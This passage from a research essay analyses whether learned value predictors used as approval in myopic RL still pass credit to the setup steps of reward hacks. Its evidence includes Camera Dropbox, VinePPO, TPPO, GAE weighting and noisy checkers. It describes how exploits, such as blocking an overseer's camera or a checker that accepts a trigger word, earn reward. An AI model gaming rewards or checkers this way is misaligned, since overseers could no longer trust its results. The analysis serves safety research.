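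Memorization does the most harm when a developer uses the predictor to score the same episodes it was trained on. The approval for each blocking push is then the memorized return of its own episode, so later rewards reinforce earlier steps, as in ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues place this at the least safe end of their list of ways to construct approval. The developer can avoid the problem by scoring each episode with a predictor fitted to other episodes.

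The same flaw has a different effect in PPO. In its simplest setting, PPO reinforces an action in proportion to the return minus the value network's estimate. If the network has memorized the return, the difference is zero and the agent learns nothing, so the developer will probably notice. Under myopic training, the estimate is itself the reward, so the agent keeps learning.

Kazemnejad and colleagues suspected that PPO's value networks partly relied on memorization. The networks' errors grew as a solution progressed, which the researchers suggest is because early steps resemble the training data while later ones are more varied. When they sampled more varied solutions, PPO didn't benefit, and its training diverged at the highest setting. Their own method, which estimates values from fresh completions, learned faster. They didn't test for memorization directly. But if predictors elsewhere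 are also most accurate early in an episode, relying on their inaccuracy for safety is risky, because setup steps tend to come then.

### How a stronger predictor can leak more

Aliasing could make a better predictor more dangerous. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the overseer of their loan environment asks a prediction market how much reward each summary will lead to. Some traders may notice that the summary's tone reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. They make money from accurate forecasts, so they don't need to mention that the designer would object. The overseer sees a high forecast, approves the summary, and rewards the exploit without knowing it exists.

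A value predictor can do the same without understanding anything about nationality. Suppose half the summaries have a slanted tone and the decisions that follow always use it, for an average reward of 1, while neutral summaries lead to an average of 0.4. If the predictor can't detect the tone, it estimates 0.7 for both kinds, so the agent has no reason to slant its summaries. A predictor that detects the tone correctly estimates 1.0 for slanted summaries and 0.4 for neutral ones, so the agent gains 0.6 by adding the slant.

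This makes the usual measures of quality misleading. A predictor is well calibrated if the steps it scores at 0.7 have an average return of 0.7, and the same holds for its other scores. Both predictors in this example are perfectly calibrated. Only the second separates the two kinds of summary, which lowers its squared error but makes it a worse source of approval.

A strong predictor could also help developers detect exploits in some tasks. An agent that ignores nationality can't average more than about 0.4 on the loan task, and an episode with one box in Camera Dropbox always scores less than 1. An estimate well above these limits is evidence of an exploit. A weak predictor might never give such a high estimate, because it averages exploits with honest episodes. The developer has to know the best honest score to use this check, and it doesn't work on pass-or-fail tasks, where an honest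 solution can earn full marks.

Choosing a weak predictor on purpose is also risky, because the agent may learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, as Choudhury's agent did. With a strong predictor, the developer has to worry about errors in the reward instead.

### What the VinePPO tests found

The best early evidence that predictors are inaccurate comes from Kazemnejad and colleagues (released 2024, published 2025). They trained two language models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of easier school maths problems. To measure the true value of a partial solution, they sampled 256 completions from it and averaged the results, then compared this average with the value network's estimate.

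For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, an estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the measured value. The value network's accuracy started low and rose to about 65%. The paper's own method, VinePPO, which by default averages the results of nine fresh completions, stayed between 70% and 90%. The network also made large errors, often giving high values to partial solutions that almost never succeeded.

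The ranking test is more relevant to setup steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same position and checked whether the network gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest measured value. For most of training, the network did little better than the 20% expected from random guessing, and it improved only slightly.

Yet these networks were well trained by the standard measure of explained variance, the share of the variation in true values that the estimates account for. They scored between 0.7 and 0.9. A network can score well on this measure by learning which problems are hard. Suppose half the problems have a 0.9 chance of success and half have 0.1, and a single step moves the chance up or down by 0.1. A network that recognizes only the problem explains 94% of the variance but can't rank two steps on the same problem. Kazemnejad and colleagues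 also found that most steps barely changed the chance of success, which leaves a network with little to learn from them.

A network like this would give little credit to the steps that set up a hack, because it barely responds to individual steps. It would give almost as little credit to honest progress, and developers have a strong incentive to fix that.

### Newer value networks

*VAPO* (2025) is a training recipe from ByteDance. Developers often copy the value network from a model that scores finished answers, which gives biased estimates for unfinished ones. Before RL begins, *VAPO* instead samples answers from a fixed model and trains the value network on the returns they earned. It also changes the network's settings for long episodes. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with the full recipe scored 60 on the AIME 2024 maths competition, compared with 5 for basic PPO and 11 for the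 recipe without this first stage. These scores don't measure how well the network ranks steps, but the first stage does produce the kind of predictor discussed here, one fitted to the returns that episodes earned.

In *Start Classifying* (2026), the network outputs probabilities for 101 narrow ranges of value instead of a single number, and PPO uses the mean of that distribution. This method, called HL-Gauss PPO, raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 15.9 to 18.7. On 7,680 partial solutions to AIME problems, it reduced the Brier score, a measure of squared error for probabilities, by 19.4% and the calibration error by 18.4%. The improvement was largest for partial solutions that would probably fail, where the Brier score fell from 0.296 to 0.121.

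The standard network had been overestimating the value of those partial solutions. If only a rare exploit can succeed after a setup step, the step's true value is low, and a network that overestimates low values could increase the credit that the step gets from the hack instead of hiding it.

The new network's estimates are better calibrated to the true success rates, but the average updates in *Start Classifying* give no sign that it is better at distinguishing one solution from another. They imply that, on AIME 2024, the standard network gave an average value of 0.77 to solutions that went on to succeed and 0.60 to those that went on to fail. For the new network, the averages were closer together, at about 0.54 and 0.46.

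*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), released in October, is aimed directly at separation. The method builds on a rule for how each new piece of text changes the chance of success. Suppose an agent has an even chance of success, and a certain step appears in 40% of the episodes that succeed from there but only 10% of those that fail. The step multiplies the odds of success by four, raising the chance to 80%. Each step thus adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. The TPPO network therefore outputs a change for each position in the text and adds up the changes to get the value, whereas a standard network estimates each value separately.

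The predictor is trained on the same final outcomes that PPO uses, and any episode that earned the reward counts as a success. If a setup step is four times as common in successful episodes because exploits succeed, it gets the same increase as a step that is four times as common because it helps honest work.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues compared estimates at nine points in each solution with the results of 128 completions from each point. They checked only whether the estimate moved in the same direction as the chance of success between neighbouring points. While they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with PPO, the standard network's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 45.9%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. In one solution, a false claim cut the chance of success by 0.99, but the network's estimate rose by 0.04.

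They then trained both kinds of network on solutions from the same fixed agent. The standard network got the direction right 50.7% of the time, and the TPPO network 52.7%. Counting only the changes they could measure more clearly raised these figures to 51.1% and 53.9%. TPPO's advantage was larger when each network trained alongside its own agent, at 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points in the last four of five checks. The agent trained with TPPO averaged 45.9% on the main maths benchmarks, compared with 37.5% for PPO and 37.6% for VAPO.

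### Whether inaccuracy still protects

These results give some support to the idea that inaccuracy offers protection. In October 2026, a value network designed to track changes in value still predicted their direction only slightly better than chance. If such a network scored a setup step only once, it might easily miss the exploit.

But training changes the agent's behaviour according to a step's average approval over many episodes, so random errors mostly cancel out. Suppose a predictor ranks the setup above the honest step in 53% of episodes and below it in 47%, with errors of similar size in both directions. Over 1,000 episodes, the setup ranks higher 60 more times than it ranks lower, so training gradually favours it. TPPO's gains in maths show that networks with poor accuracy on individual changes can still be useful for training. Training with the same networks could therefore reinforce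 an exploit. Only an error that undervalues the setup every time it appears would prevent this.

The error also has to affect hacking credit more than honest credit. Suppose the predictor passes on a share h of the honest route's advantage over a setup that isn't exploited, and a share x of the hacking credit. The setup and the honest route then have equal estimates when

q = q\* × h/x

Inaccuracy can therefore make the exploit more attractive: if h is 0.5 and x is 1, the break-even rate falls from 0.31 to 0.15.

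A setup may be easier to recognize than honest progress. In the coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the agent wrote tests that all had the same correct output, a pattern that even a simple text model could pick up. Judging whether a line of a proof helps requires much more understanding. But a new exploit is rare, which makes its setup harder to recognize, at least early in training. The maths experiments can't show which effect is larger because none of them included a known exploit.

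Researchers could measure h and x with existing methods. They could take a task with a known exploit, sample 256 completions, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did for maths, after setup steps and after honest steps, and check how much of each difference the predictor reproduces. They would have to repeat the measurement for each new predictor, since a better predictor could raise x without any change in the agent.

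A developer can also replace the value network with fresh completions, as VinePPO does. These made each round of training up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model, but it still matched PPO's best result in about two-thirds of the time PPO took. On average, though, the completions give the setup steps full credit for the hack's payoff, so a developer who switched to this method would lose any protection a poor value network had provided.

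### Heath's learned-approval pilot

In Heath's Camera Dropbox pilot (March 2026), approval was the score of a simple intended-behaviour classifier minus the score of an exploit classifier. Heath varied the amount of classifier data, the calibration method, the agent's optimization horizon, and the length of training, from 768 to 3,072 steps.

In the best run, the agent produced no exploits and showed the intended behaviour in 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. In the other 88.1% it did neither. This was the best result from a set of configurations, most of which were run only once, so a repeat might well do worse.

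The agent had very little time to learn. A failed episode lasts 50 moves, so if each training step is one move, the best run's 1,536 steps would cover about 31 failed episodes. The longest runs would cover about 61, and the original experiments, with about a million steps, would cover about 20,000.

An agent this weak would rarely exploit the game even if its approval encouraged it to. The exploit requires putting two boxes in the hole, and this agent managed the intended single box about one time in eight. As a rough guide, if the second box were as hard as the first, the agent would get both in about 1.4% of episodes, even with the camera always blocked. We would therefore expect to see no exploits whether the approval was safe or too weak to teach the agent anything.

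The 91.5% exploit rate for ordinary RL doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because it comes from the million-step runs. A fairer comparison would train ordinary RL for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent didn't exploit either, the lack of exploits under learned approval couldn't be credited to the approval method. A more informative experiment would keep training with learned approval until the agent reliably got one box into the hole, then check whether it had begun to block the camera and score twice.

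Even then, Heath's classifiers would be a poor guide to value predictors. A better exploit classifier subtracts more approval from the blocking push, so improving it should make the agent safer. But when q is high, a better predictor of returns should make the agent less safe, because it credits the push with more of the second box's reward.

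## Distance from setup to payoff

In the Camera Dropbox example, roughly a dozen moves separate the push that blocks the camera from the reward for the second box. Language models can face much longer gaps. According to Zhang, a hard competition maths problem can take 10,000 to 30,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Zhang also says an agent fixing a bug in a large codebase may need more than 100 turns and 500,000 tokens.

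A setup step often gets less credit when its payoff comes much later, for several separate reasons. The agent has more chances to drop the exploit along the way, some training methods give less weight to later rewards, and random events in between make the credit harder to measure. Further training can undo some of these effects, so a developer who relies on distance for safety needs to know which one is reducing the credit.

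### Full returns carry the payoff any distance

A predictor fitted to full, undiscounted returns gives the setup step the same average credit however late the payoff arrives, as long as q, X and N stay the same. Wang and colleagues point out in their work on TPPO that when a language model is rewarded only at the end of an episode, every position has the same training target, the final result. If a solution succeeds, the target is 1 from the first token to the last.

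Camera Dropbox deducts 0.01 from the reward for each move, so an exploit that takes ten more moves earns 1.70 instead of 1.80. This raises the break-even rate from 0.31 to 0.33. The extra moves reduce what the exploit earns, but the blocking push still gets full credit for what remains.

### Staying on course

A longer exploit gives the agent more chances to do something else. Suppose the exploit takes d steps after the setup, and at each one the agent stays on course with probability 0.9. If the steps are independent, then

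q = 0.9^d

With the earlier returns for Camera Dropbox, an 11-step gap gives a q of 0.314, so blocking the camera is worth 0.91, just above the honest route's 0.90. At 12 steps, q is 0.282 and the push is worth 0.87, so the honest route wins. The distance at which this happens depends heavily on how reliable the agent is:

| Chance of staying on course at each step | Gap at which q falls below break-even |
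|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12 steps |
| 0.95 | 23 steps |
| 0.99 | 118 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,179 steps |

An agent that makes mistakes a tenth as often can therefore sustain an exploit about ten times as long. Developers train agents to be reliable over long tasks, which will tend to weaken the protection that mistakes provide against long exploits, even if the developers never think about exploits.

The formula may also overstate the protection. A wrong move in a gridworld usually delays the agent by a couple of steps, and it can then continue the exploit. An unreliable agent will probably also be slow at the honest task. If that lowers the honest route's return from 0.90 to 0.60, the blocking push keeps the higher estimated value until the gap reaches 25 steps.

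If the developer keeps refitting the predictor, the agent can also learn a long exploit backwards from its end, so the gap between setup and payoff can delay the exploit without preventing it. In a 12-step exploit, an agent with five steps left has a 0.59 chance of finishing, so the predictor values that position at 1.27. Approval then favours continuing the exploit from there, and the agent becomes more reliable over the last few steps. If the last six steps become certain, only the first six can go wrong, so q for the blocking push rises from 0.28 to 0.53 and the push is worth 1.19.

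### Discounting and λ-weighting

Some training targets shrink distant rewards directly. With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives d steps later counts for γ^d of its size. Over 100 steps, that fraction is 0.90 for γ = 0.999, 0.37 for γ = 0.99 and 0.006 for γ = 0.95. More training doesn't undo the shrinkage, because the predictor is learning the discounted return.

Discounting could therefore limit how much a hack's distant payoff raises the value of its setup steps, but it equally reduces the credit for honest work that is rewarded late. Developers of language models rarely use it. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that the common practice is to set γ to 1, which means no discounting.

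A second parameter, λ, also shrinks distant rewards, but in a way that training can reverse. PPO usually calculates advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). The calculation starts from the temporal-difference (TD) error,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

which is the reward plus the estimated value after a step, minus the estimated value before it. A positive error means that the step turned out better than the earlier estimate. GAE adds up the errors from the current step onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

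A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

In standard PPO, the value network then learns from the target V(s_t) + A_t. If λ is 1 and γ is 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and the target is the full return. If λ is lower, an error d steps later has a weight of (γλ)^d. For 100 steps, the weights are:

| γ | λ | Weight after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.006 |
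| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.002 |

The third row is a common setting for language models, and *VAPO* describes its weight as effectively zero. This setting limits a setup step to 0.6% of the credit for a payoff 100 steps later, but only at the start of training.

The payoff can also raise the setup's estimated value through the estimates for the steps in between. Suppose the network has learned to give a high value to boards where the camera is blocked and the second box stands next to the hole. Reaching such a board now produces a positive TD error, well before the reward arrives. That error raises the values of slightly earlier boards, which in turn raise the values of boards before them. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping.

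When all the estimates are exact, the TD errors average zero, so the target equals the exact value on average for any λ. With a table of values, λ therefore affects how quickly the estimates reach the exact values, but not what those values are. A neural network's estimates may never reach them, because errors at later positions spread to earlier ones.

### One step per pass

With λ = 0, GAE becomes one-step TD learning. The target for each position is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next position. If all estimates start at zero, the first pass through an episode raises only the estimate for the position just before the payoff. The second pass raises the estimate for the position before that, and each later pass extends the increase one step further back.

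Higher values of λ carry it back faster. For the next table, suppose a fixed sequence of moves leads from the setup to the payoff and γ is 1. The payoff's TD error comes 100 steps after that of the setup, and each pass calculates every target from the old estimates before replacing them all. The percentages show how much of the payoff has reached the setup:

| Passes | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
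|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 12% | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 44% | over 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 97% | over 99% | 100% |
| 101 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At λ = 0.95, nearly all the credit reaches the setup step within ten passes. If a test measures the step's estimated value after only one pass, the predictor could look safe just because it is early in training.

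Real training is slower than this because each update moves an estimate only part of the way to its target. With λ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first increase to reach the estimate ten steps back is one ten-billionth of the payoff. But updating the estimates from the end of an episode to its start can carry the payoff back much faster than in the table.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the reward's delay. Averaging full returns avoids that bias, but the averages are noisy because many things can happen before the reward arrives.

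RUDDER addresses this by moving the reward to earlier steps. It trains a network to predict the return of a whole episode, then gives each step a reward equal to the change that step makes in the prediction. In the ideal case, the expected future reward after every step is zero, so the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward. The optimal policies are the same as under the original reward. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than TD methods.

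This is close to the approval a myopic agent would need to match ordinary RL. In Camera Dropbox, ideal redistribution would move the second box's payoff to the steps that made it more likely, including the blocking push, however many moves came in between. Zhang traces several current methods for language models back to this idea. Because work on delayed rewards aims to get credit to early steps, it tends to remove whatever protection distance provides.

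Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe how this method can miss a setup step. If later states reveal the return, the network can predict it from those states and give no credit to the action that caused it. For example, the network can infer the payoff from a board with both boxes gone, without any information about the push. A value predictor can't use this shortcut when it scores the push, because it has to estimate the return before the later boards exist.

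### Random events before the payoff

In agent tasks, chance also affects what happens between setup and payoff. Zhang lists tool calls that fail or time out, web pages that change, code that gives different results on different runs, and users who reply unpredictably. Events that stop the exploit lower q and therefore the hacking credit. If an event only adds noise to the return, the average credit doesn't change, but the predictor needs more episodes to learn it.

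Suppose q is 0.5, so that blocking the camera is worth 1.15, or 0.25 more than the honest route. Returns vary even without random events, because only half the completions exploit. Now let each step between setup and payoff add an independent random amount to the return, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows roughly how many episodes with a blocked camera it takes before the lead of 0.25 is twice the standard error of their average return:

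| Steps with random events | Standard deviation of the return | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 27 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 33 |
| 100 | 1.19 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 3.23 | 667 |

The hacking credit is 0.65 in every row. If the training data contained 125 episodes with a blocked camera, the lead would be detectable over a 100-step gap but not over a 1,000-step gap. Collecting more data would make it detectable over the longer gap too, so that gap would no longer offer protection.

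These numbers depend on how the random events combine. A server outage that affects many steps at once adds more variance than independent events of the same size. On a pass-or-fail task, the variance of the result can't exceed 0.25, however long the episode is. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio is 100 times worse for 100 turns than for one, but later warns that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general. The variance of the agent's updates also depends on the baseline, the mix of episodes, and how the updates for different actions are correlated.

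The main reason to choose a λ below 1 is to reduce variance. Yuan and colleagues write the variance of the GAE sum as the sum of the TD errors' variances, each multiplied by λ^{2l} for an error l steps later, plus terms for the correlations between the errors. If the errors are independent and equally variable, the variance from 100 of them is 100 times that of a single error at λ = 1, but about 10 times at λ = 0.95. However, a lower λ also makes the sum depend more on the value network's estimates.

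### Settings for long reasoning

That reliance caused trouble when Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths using standard PPO with λ = 0.95. The model's answers became much shorter, and it scored only 5.6% on AIME. They found that the value network gave early tokens too much credit because it started as a copy of a model that scores finished answers. They also found that the final reward faded before it reached those tokens.

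They fixed the first problem by training the value network before RL began, a step that *VAPO* later adopted. To address the second, they set λ to 1 for the value network and used a lower λ for the policy. The score rose to 41.9% with the policy's λ at 0.99, compared with 41.3% at 0.95, 34.3% at 0.9 and 29.4% at 1.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from stopping the reward from fading. In a separate test without separate λ settings for the two networks, the score fell to 29.4%, the same as the score reported for λ = 1 in both. If that test used λ = 1 for both, the drop came from noisier policy updates rather than a fading reward. *VAPO* reports a similar drop, from 60 to 33, without the separate settings and attributes it to the fading reward.

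When a developer uses a value network's estimates as approval, the λ used to train that network matters more than the λ used to train the policy. A value network trained with λ = 1 learns from full returns, so its target for a setup step includes the whole payoff. Using its estimates as approval would therefore give a myopic agent credit for the payoff at the setup step, even if the same network had been used to train a policy with λ = 0.95.

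The *VAPO* recipe also adjusts the policy's λ to the length l of each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l)

This gives 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. In the longer response, a TD error 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.82 instead of 0.006. Across all 10,000 tokens, the weight is only about two billionths, so credit for the earliest tokens still has to come through the value network. Removing this adjustment lowered the score from 60 to 45.

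The size of these gains may depend on the baseline. Wang and colleagues found that VAPO scored 32.0% on average with a 4-billion-parameter model, below PPO's 34.6%, and matched PPO with an 8-billion-parameter model. Their PPO value network already learned from full returns, and they limited training responses to 8,192 tokens, so VAPO had less to fix.

GRPO, another popular method, has no value network. It compares each answer's result with the average for several answers to the same question, and gives every token in an answer the same credit, regardless of its distance from the payoff. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond et al., 2025) adds λ-weighting, so that the signal at each position also reinforces earlier tokens, with a weight of (γλ)^l for a token l places back. The best results came with λ = 0.99, which gives a token 100 places back a weight of 0.37. The other value tested, 0.98, gives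 it a weight of 0.13. A variant that gave extra weight to the start of the answer sometimes did better still.

Their method improved average scores on five maths benchmarks by about three points over GRPO, but it made training less stable. They tested it only on maths and on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method doesn't use a value predictor, so the result provides little direct evidence about credit for reward hacking. It suggests that developers may improve performance by reinforcing early tokens more strongly.

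### Turns and tokens

For agents, the effect of λ depends on whether each turn or each token counts as a step. In one case that Zhang cites, agents fixing software bugs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode, or roughly 2,000 tokens per turn. Suppose an agent sets up an exploit ten turns before the payoff. If each turn counts as a step, λ = 0.95 gives the payoff's TD error a weight of 0.60. If each token counts as a step, the gap is about 20,000 steps and the weight is practically zero.

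Agent developers also have a practical reason to use bootstrapped estimates. Sampling several completions from each step requires rerunning the environment each time, with fresh sandboxes and real tool calls. According to Zhang, the AgentPRM method avoids this by training a turn-level value network with TD learning and GAE, and its developers report eight times the sample efficiency of training on sampled completions. An exploit's payoff may take longer to reach the setup in such a network, but it has far fewer steps to cross because each step is a whole turn.

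### Longer horizons and more boxes in Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues varied a different kind of distance, the agent's optimization horizon, in Camera Dropbox. With a horizon of M steps, training counts the rewards from the next M steps and ignores any that come later. A horizon of 1 gives MONA, and a horizon of 50, the full length of an episode, gives ordinary RL. Unlike discounting, a limited horizon counts nearby rewards in full and guarantees that rewards beyond it have no direct effect.

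Longer horizons made the exploit more likely, and an agent with noisy approval or none needed a longer horizon to do the task well. But the agent avoided the exploit more reliably with no approval than with very noisy approval.

Farquhar and colleagues then enlarged the grid, which lengthened both the honest route and the exploit. The agent needed a longer horizon to learn either one. The overall pattern stayed the same, so lengthening the task didn't make the exploit harder relative to honest play.

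To lengthen the exploit separately, they built a version with four semi-transparent boxes and varied whether the agent needed one, two or three to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the exploit appeared. They caution that developers should choose the horizon conservatively because they won't know in advance how complex an exploit is.

These experiments vary how far ahead the agent optimizes. The approval came from the corrected reward, so no predictor was trained on the outcomes of episodes. A predictor fitted to full returns would include the reward for the second box however many steps later it came, and an agent with a horizon of 1 would receive that credit through its approval. The box-count results therefore don't show that myopic training with such a predictor would be safer against longer exploits.

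The number of boxes could still matter to a predictor through q. Suppose blocking the camera takes three boxes, and the agent goes on to place the next box half the time. Once all three are in place, it exploits the blocked camera in 80% of episodes. Keeping the earlier returns for simplicity, the predictor would give these values:

| Setup step | q | Value | Compared with the honest route (0.90) |
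|---|---|---|---|
| First box | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.14 lower |
| Second box | 0.4 | 1.02 | 0.12 higher |
| Third box | 0.8 | 1.54 | 0.64 higher |

At first, approval discourages the agent from placing the first box. But whenever the agent places it anyway, perhaps on an honest route, approval encourages it to place the other two. If the agent learned to place them every time, q for the first box would also rise to 0.8, and a refitted predictor would value all three steps at 1.54.

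A direct test would keep the agent's horizon at 1, use a predictor fitted to full returns as approval, and vary the number of boxes. Researchers would also need to measure q after each setup step by sampling completions. If the estimated credit fell only as fast as q(X − N), the greater difficulty of finishing a longer exploit would explain the drop. If it fell faster, the predictor would be underestimating the credit for steps further from the payoff, and researchers could check whether more data or training fixed this.

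## Noise in the outcome labels

A value predictor learns from recorded outcomes, some of which are wrong. A test can crash at random, or a checker can reject a correct answer because of its format. These errors remove the credit that a setup step gets from the hack only if they lower the average outcome recorded after that step, relative to the honest alternative. Other errors only increase the number of episodes the predictor needs to learn the difference.

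Here, a label is an error if it differs from the reward that the training rule specifies. Rewarding two boxes in the hole is not an error, because the Camera Dropbox rule gives reward for both. Research on imperfect checkers usually compares the label with the right answer instead, so it counts an accepted exploit as an error.

### Errors that average to zero

Suppose each recorded return is the true return plus a random error with a mean of zero. Like random events between setup and payoff, these errors leave the average credit unchanged. If true returns after the setup have standard deviation σ and the errors have standard deviation τ, the mean of n episodes has a standard error of √((σ² + τ²)/n). For the setup's lead g over the honest route to be at least twice this standard error, the data must contain

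n ≥ 4(σ² + τ²) / g²

episodes with the setup. The formula treats the honest route's value as known, because honest episodes are usually much more common.

When q is 0.8, the push that blocks the camera leads by 0.64, and σ is 0.52. Without label errors, three episodes are enough to detect this lead. With errors of standard deviation 2, which is more than the exploit's return of 1.80, detecting it takes 42 episodes. The earlier example had 125 episodes with a blocked camera, so the lead would be detectable even with this much noise.

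Noise obscures small leads more than large ones. At q = 0.35, just above the break-even rate, the push leads by only 0.055. The predictor then needs about 510 episodes to detect the lead if the labels have no errors, and about 5,800 if they do.

### Random flips of pass-or-fail labels

On a pass-or-fail task, the simplest noise flips each label with probability η. A step that leads to success with probability V gets a recorded success in two ways: the episode succeeds and the label survives, or the episode fails and the label flips. The recorded success rate is therefore

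V(1 − η) + (1 − V)η = η + (1 − 2η)V

Suppose the setup leads to a recorded pass 80% of the time without noise, and the honest step 50% of the time. At η = 0.1, the rates become 0.74 and 0.50, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24. The setup still ranks higher. The last column applies the sample-size formula to this example:

| Flip rate (η) | Setup | Honest step | Gap | Setup episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
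| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 66 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 274 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

Above 0.5, the ranking reverses.

Real checkers rarely accept failures and reject successes at the same rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the general formula. If a checker accepts failures at rate ρ⁺ and rejects successes at rate ρ⁻, the recorded value is ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)V. This shifts and shrinks A, X and N in the same way, so the break-even rate, (A − N)/(X − N), doesn't change.

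The factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is called Youden's index, J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how J affects a model trained by RL with a noisy checker. In the paper's idealized setting, if J is positive, the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would with a perfect checker, only more slowly. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, the direction of learning also changed at J = 0.

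Models can learn even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on competition maths, compared with 75.85% without flips. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. These experiments trained models directly on the rewards, without a value predictor, but they give little reason to expect random flips to stop a predictor from learning that a setup leads to reward.

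A label flip that looks random can also be the exploit's payoff. In the Loan Applications task, Farquhar and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, then chose nationalities to match the resulting labels. The flips are noise to a predictor that uses only income and expenses, but not to one that detects hints about nationality. The exploit earns its extra reward on exactly the applications that the first predictor would treat as mislabelled.

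### Errors that depend on the exploit

Noise removes credit when it falls mainly on the exploit. Suppose a share f of attempted exploits fail, or succeed but go into the records as failures. The average return X then falls, and the break-even rate rises. If a failed attempt earns N, the same as not trying, the effect is the same as with a predictor that passes on only a share 1 − f of the hacking credit: the break-even rate becomes q\*/(1 − f), where q now counts attempts. If a failed attempt earns less than N, the rate rises faster. With the earlier Camera Dropbox returns:

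| Share of exploits that fail | Break-even rate if a failure earns 0.50 | Break-even rate if a failure earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 70% | The setup never wins | The setup never wins |

More data doesn't weaken this protection, because the lower value of X is now the correct average. But the protection disappears if the agent learns to make the exploit work more reliably.

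In the closest experiment, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. Its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted a random half of all wrong answers, accuracy was still 82.2%, because the model could not learn to trigger random errors as it had learned to write "python".

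They then made the word work only some of the time. When it worked in 80% of cases, training was much slower but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model's accuracy started to collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the word worked half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with a correct checker.

These results fit the idea that the models favored whichever strategy earned more reward. A word that always works earns more than honest arithmetic at 85.6% accuracy, while one that works 80% or 50% of the time earns less. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models began at about 20% accuracy, when even the word that worked half the time earned more. Presumably they improved at arithmetic before they came to depend on the word. The exploit also took a single response, so the experiment measures how unreliable reward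 affects the exploit itself, not the credit given to an earlier setup step.

Errors can also favour the exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based maths checkers accept, on average, only 86% to 93% of correct answers, mostly because they reject unexpected formats. Suppose the honest step succeeds 90% of the time (A = 0.90), the setup without the exploit succeeds 50% of the time (N = 0.50), and the exploit always passes. The break-even rate is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. If the checker wrongly rejects 14% of honest successes but never the exploit, A falls to 0.774 and N to 0.43, which lowers the break-even rate to 0.60. The setup therefore becomes more attractive even though the checker is stricter on average.

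The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much credit for hacking will get through. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker with fewer errors could do more harm. One version accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. Accepting wrong answers within the same distance on only one side led to worse final accuracy.

But a persistent error leads to an exploit only if the agent can find and repeat whatever triggers it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies real unit tests, whose mistakes recur on the same tasks rather than at random. In one such experiment, summarized by Gupta and Joshi, leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on other problems barely changed. The amount of wrong code that passed didn't grow over 800 training steps.

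If a model can produce a hack that the checker accepts, the labels will not discourage that hack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the usual training objective depends only on how often the checker accepts a response, so correct answers and accepted hacks count equally.

### Small samples

A predictor trained on few examples of a setup can be wrong even if every label is correct, and noise in the labels adds further error. When a developer labels a step with the share of K completions that succeed, the label's standard error is √(V(1 − V)/K), where V is the step's true chance of success. If V is 50%, the standard error is 0.18 with eight completions, 0.13 with 16 and 0.03 with 256. If one step succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, labels from eight completions of each will rank the worse step higher about 25% of the time and tie about 18% of the time. Lee and colleagues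 note that reliable labels need many completions, which take a lot of compute.

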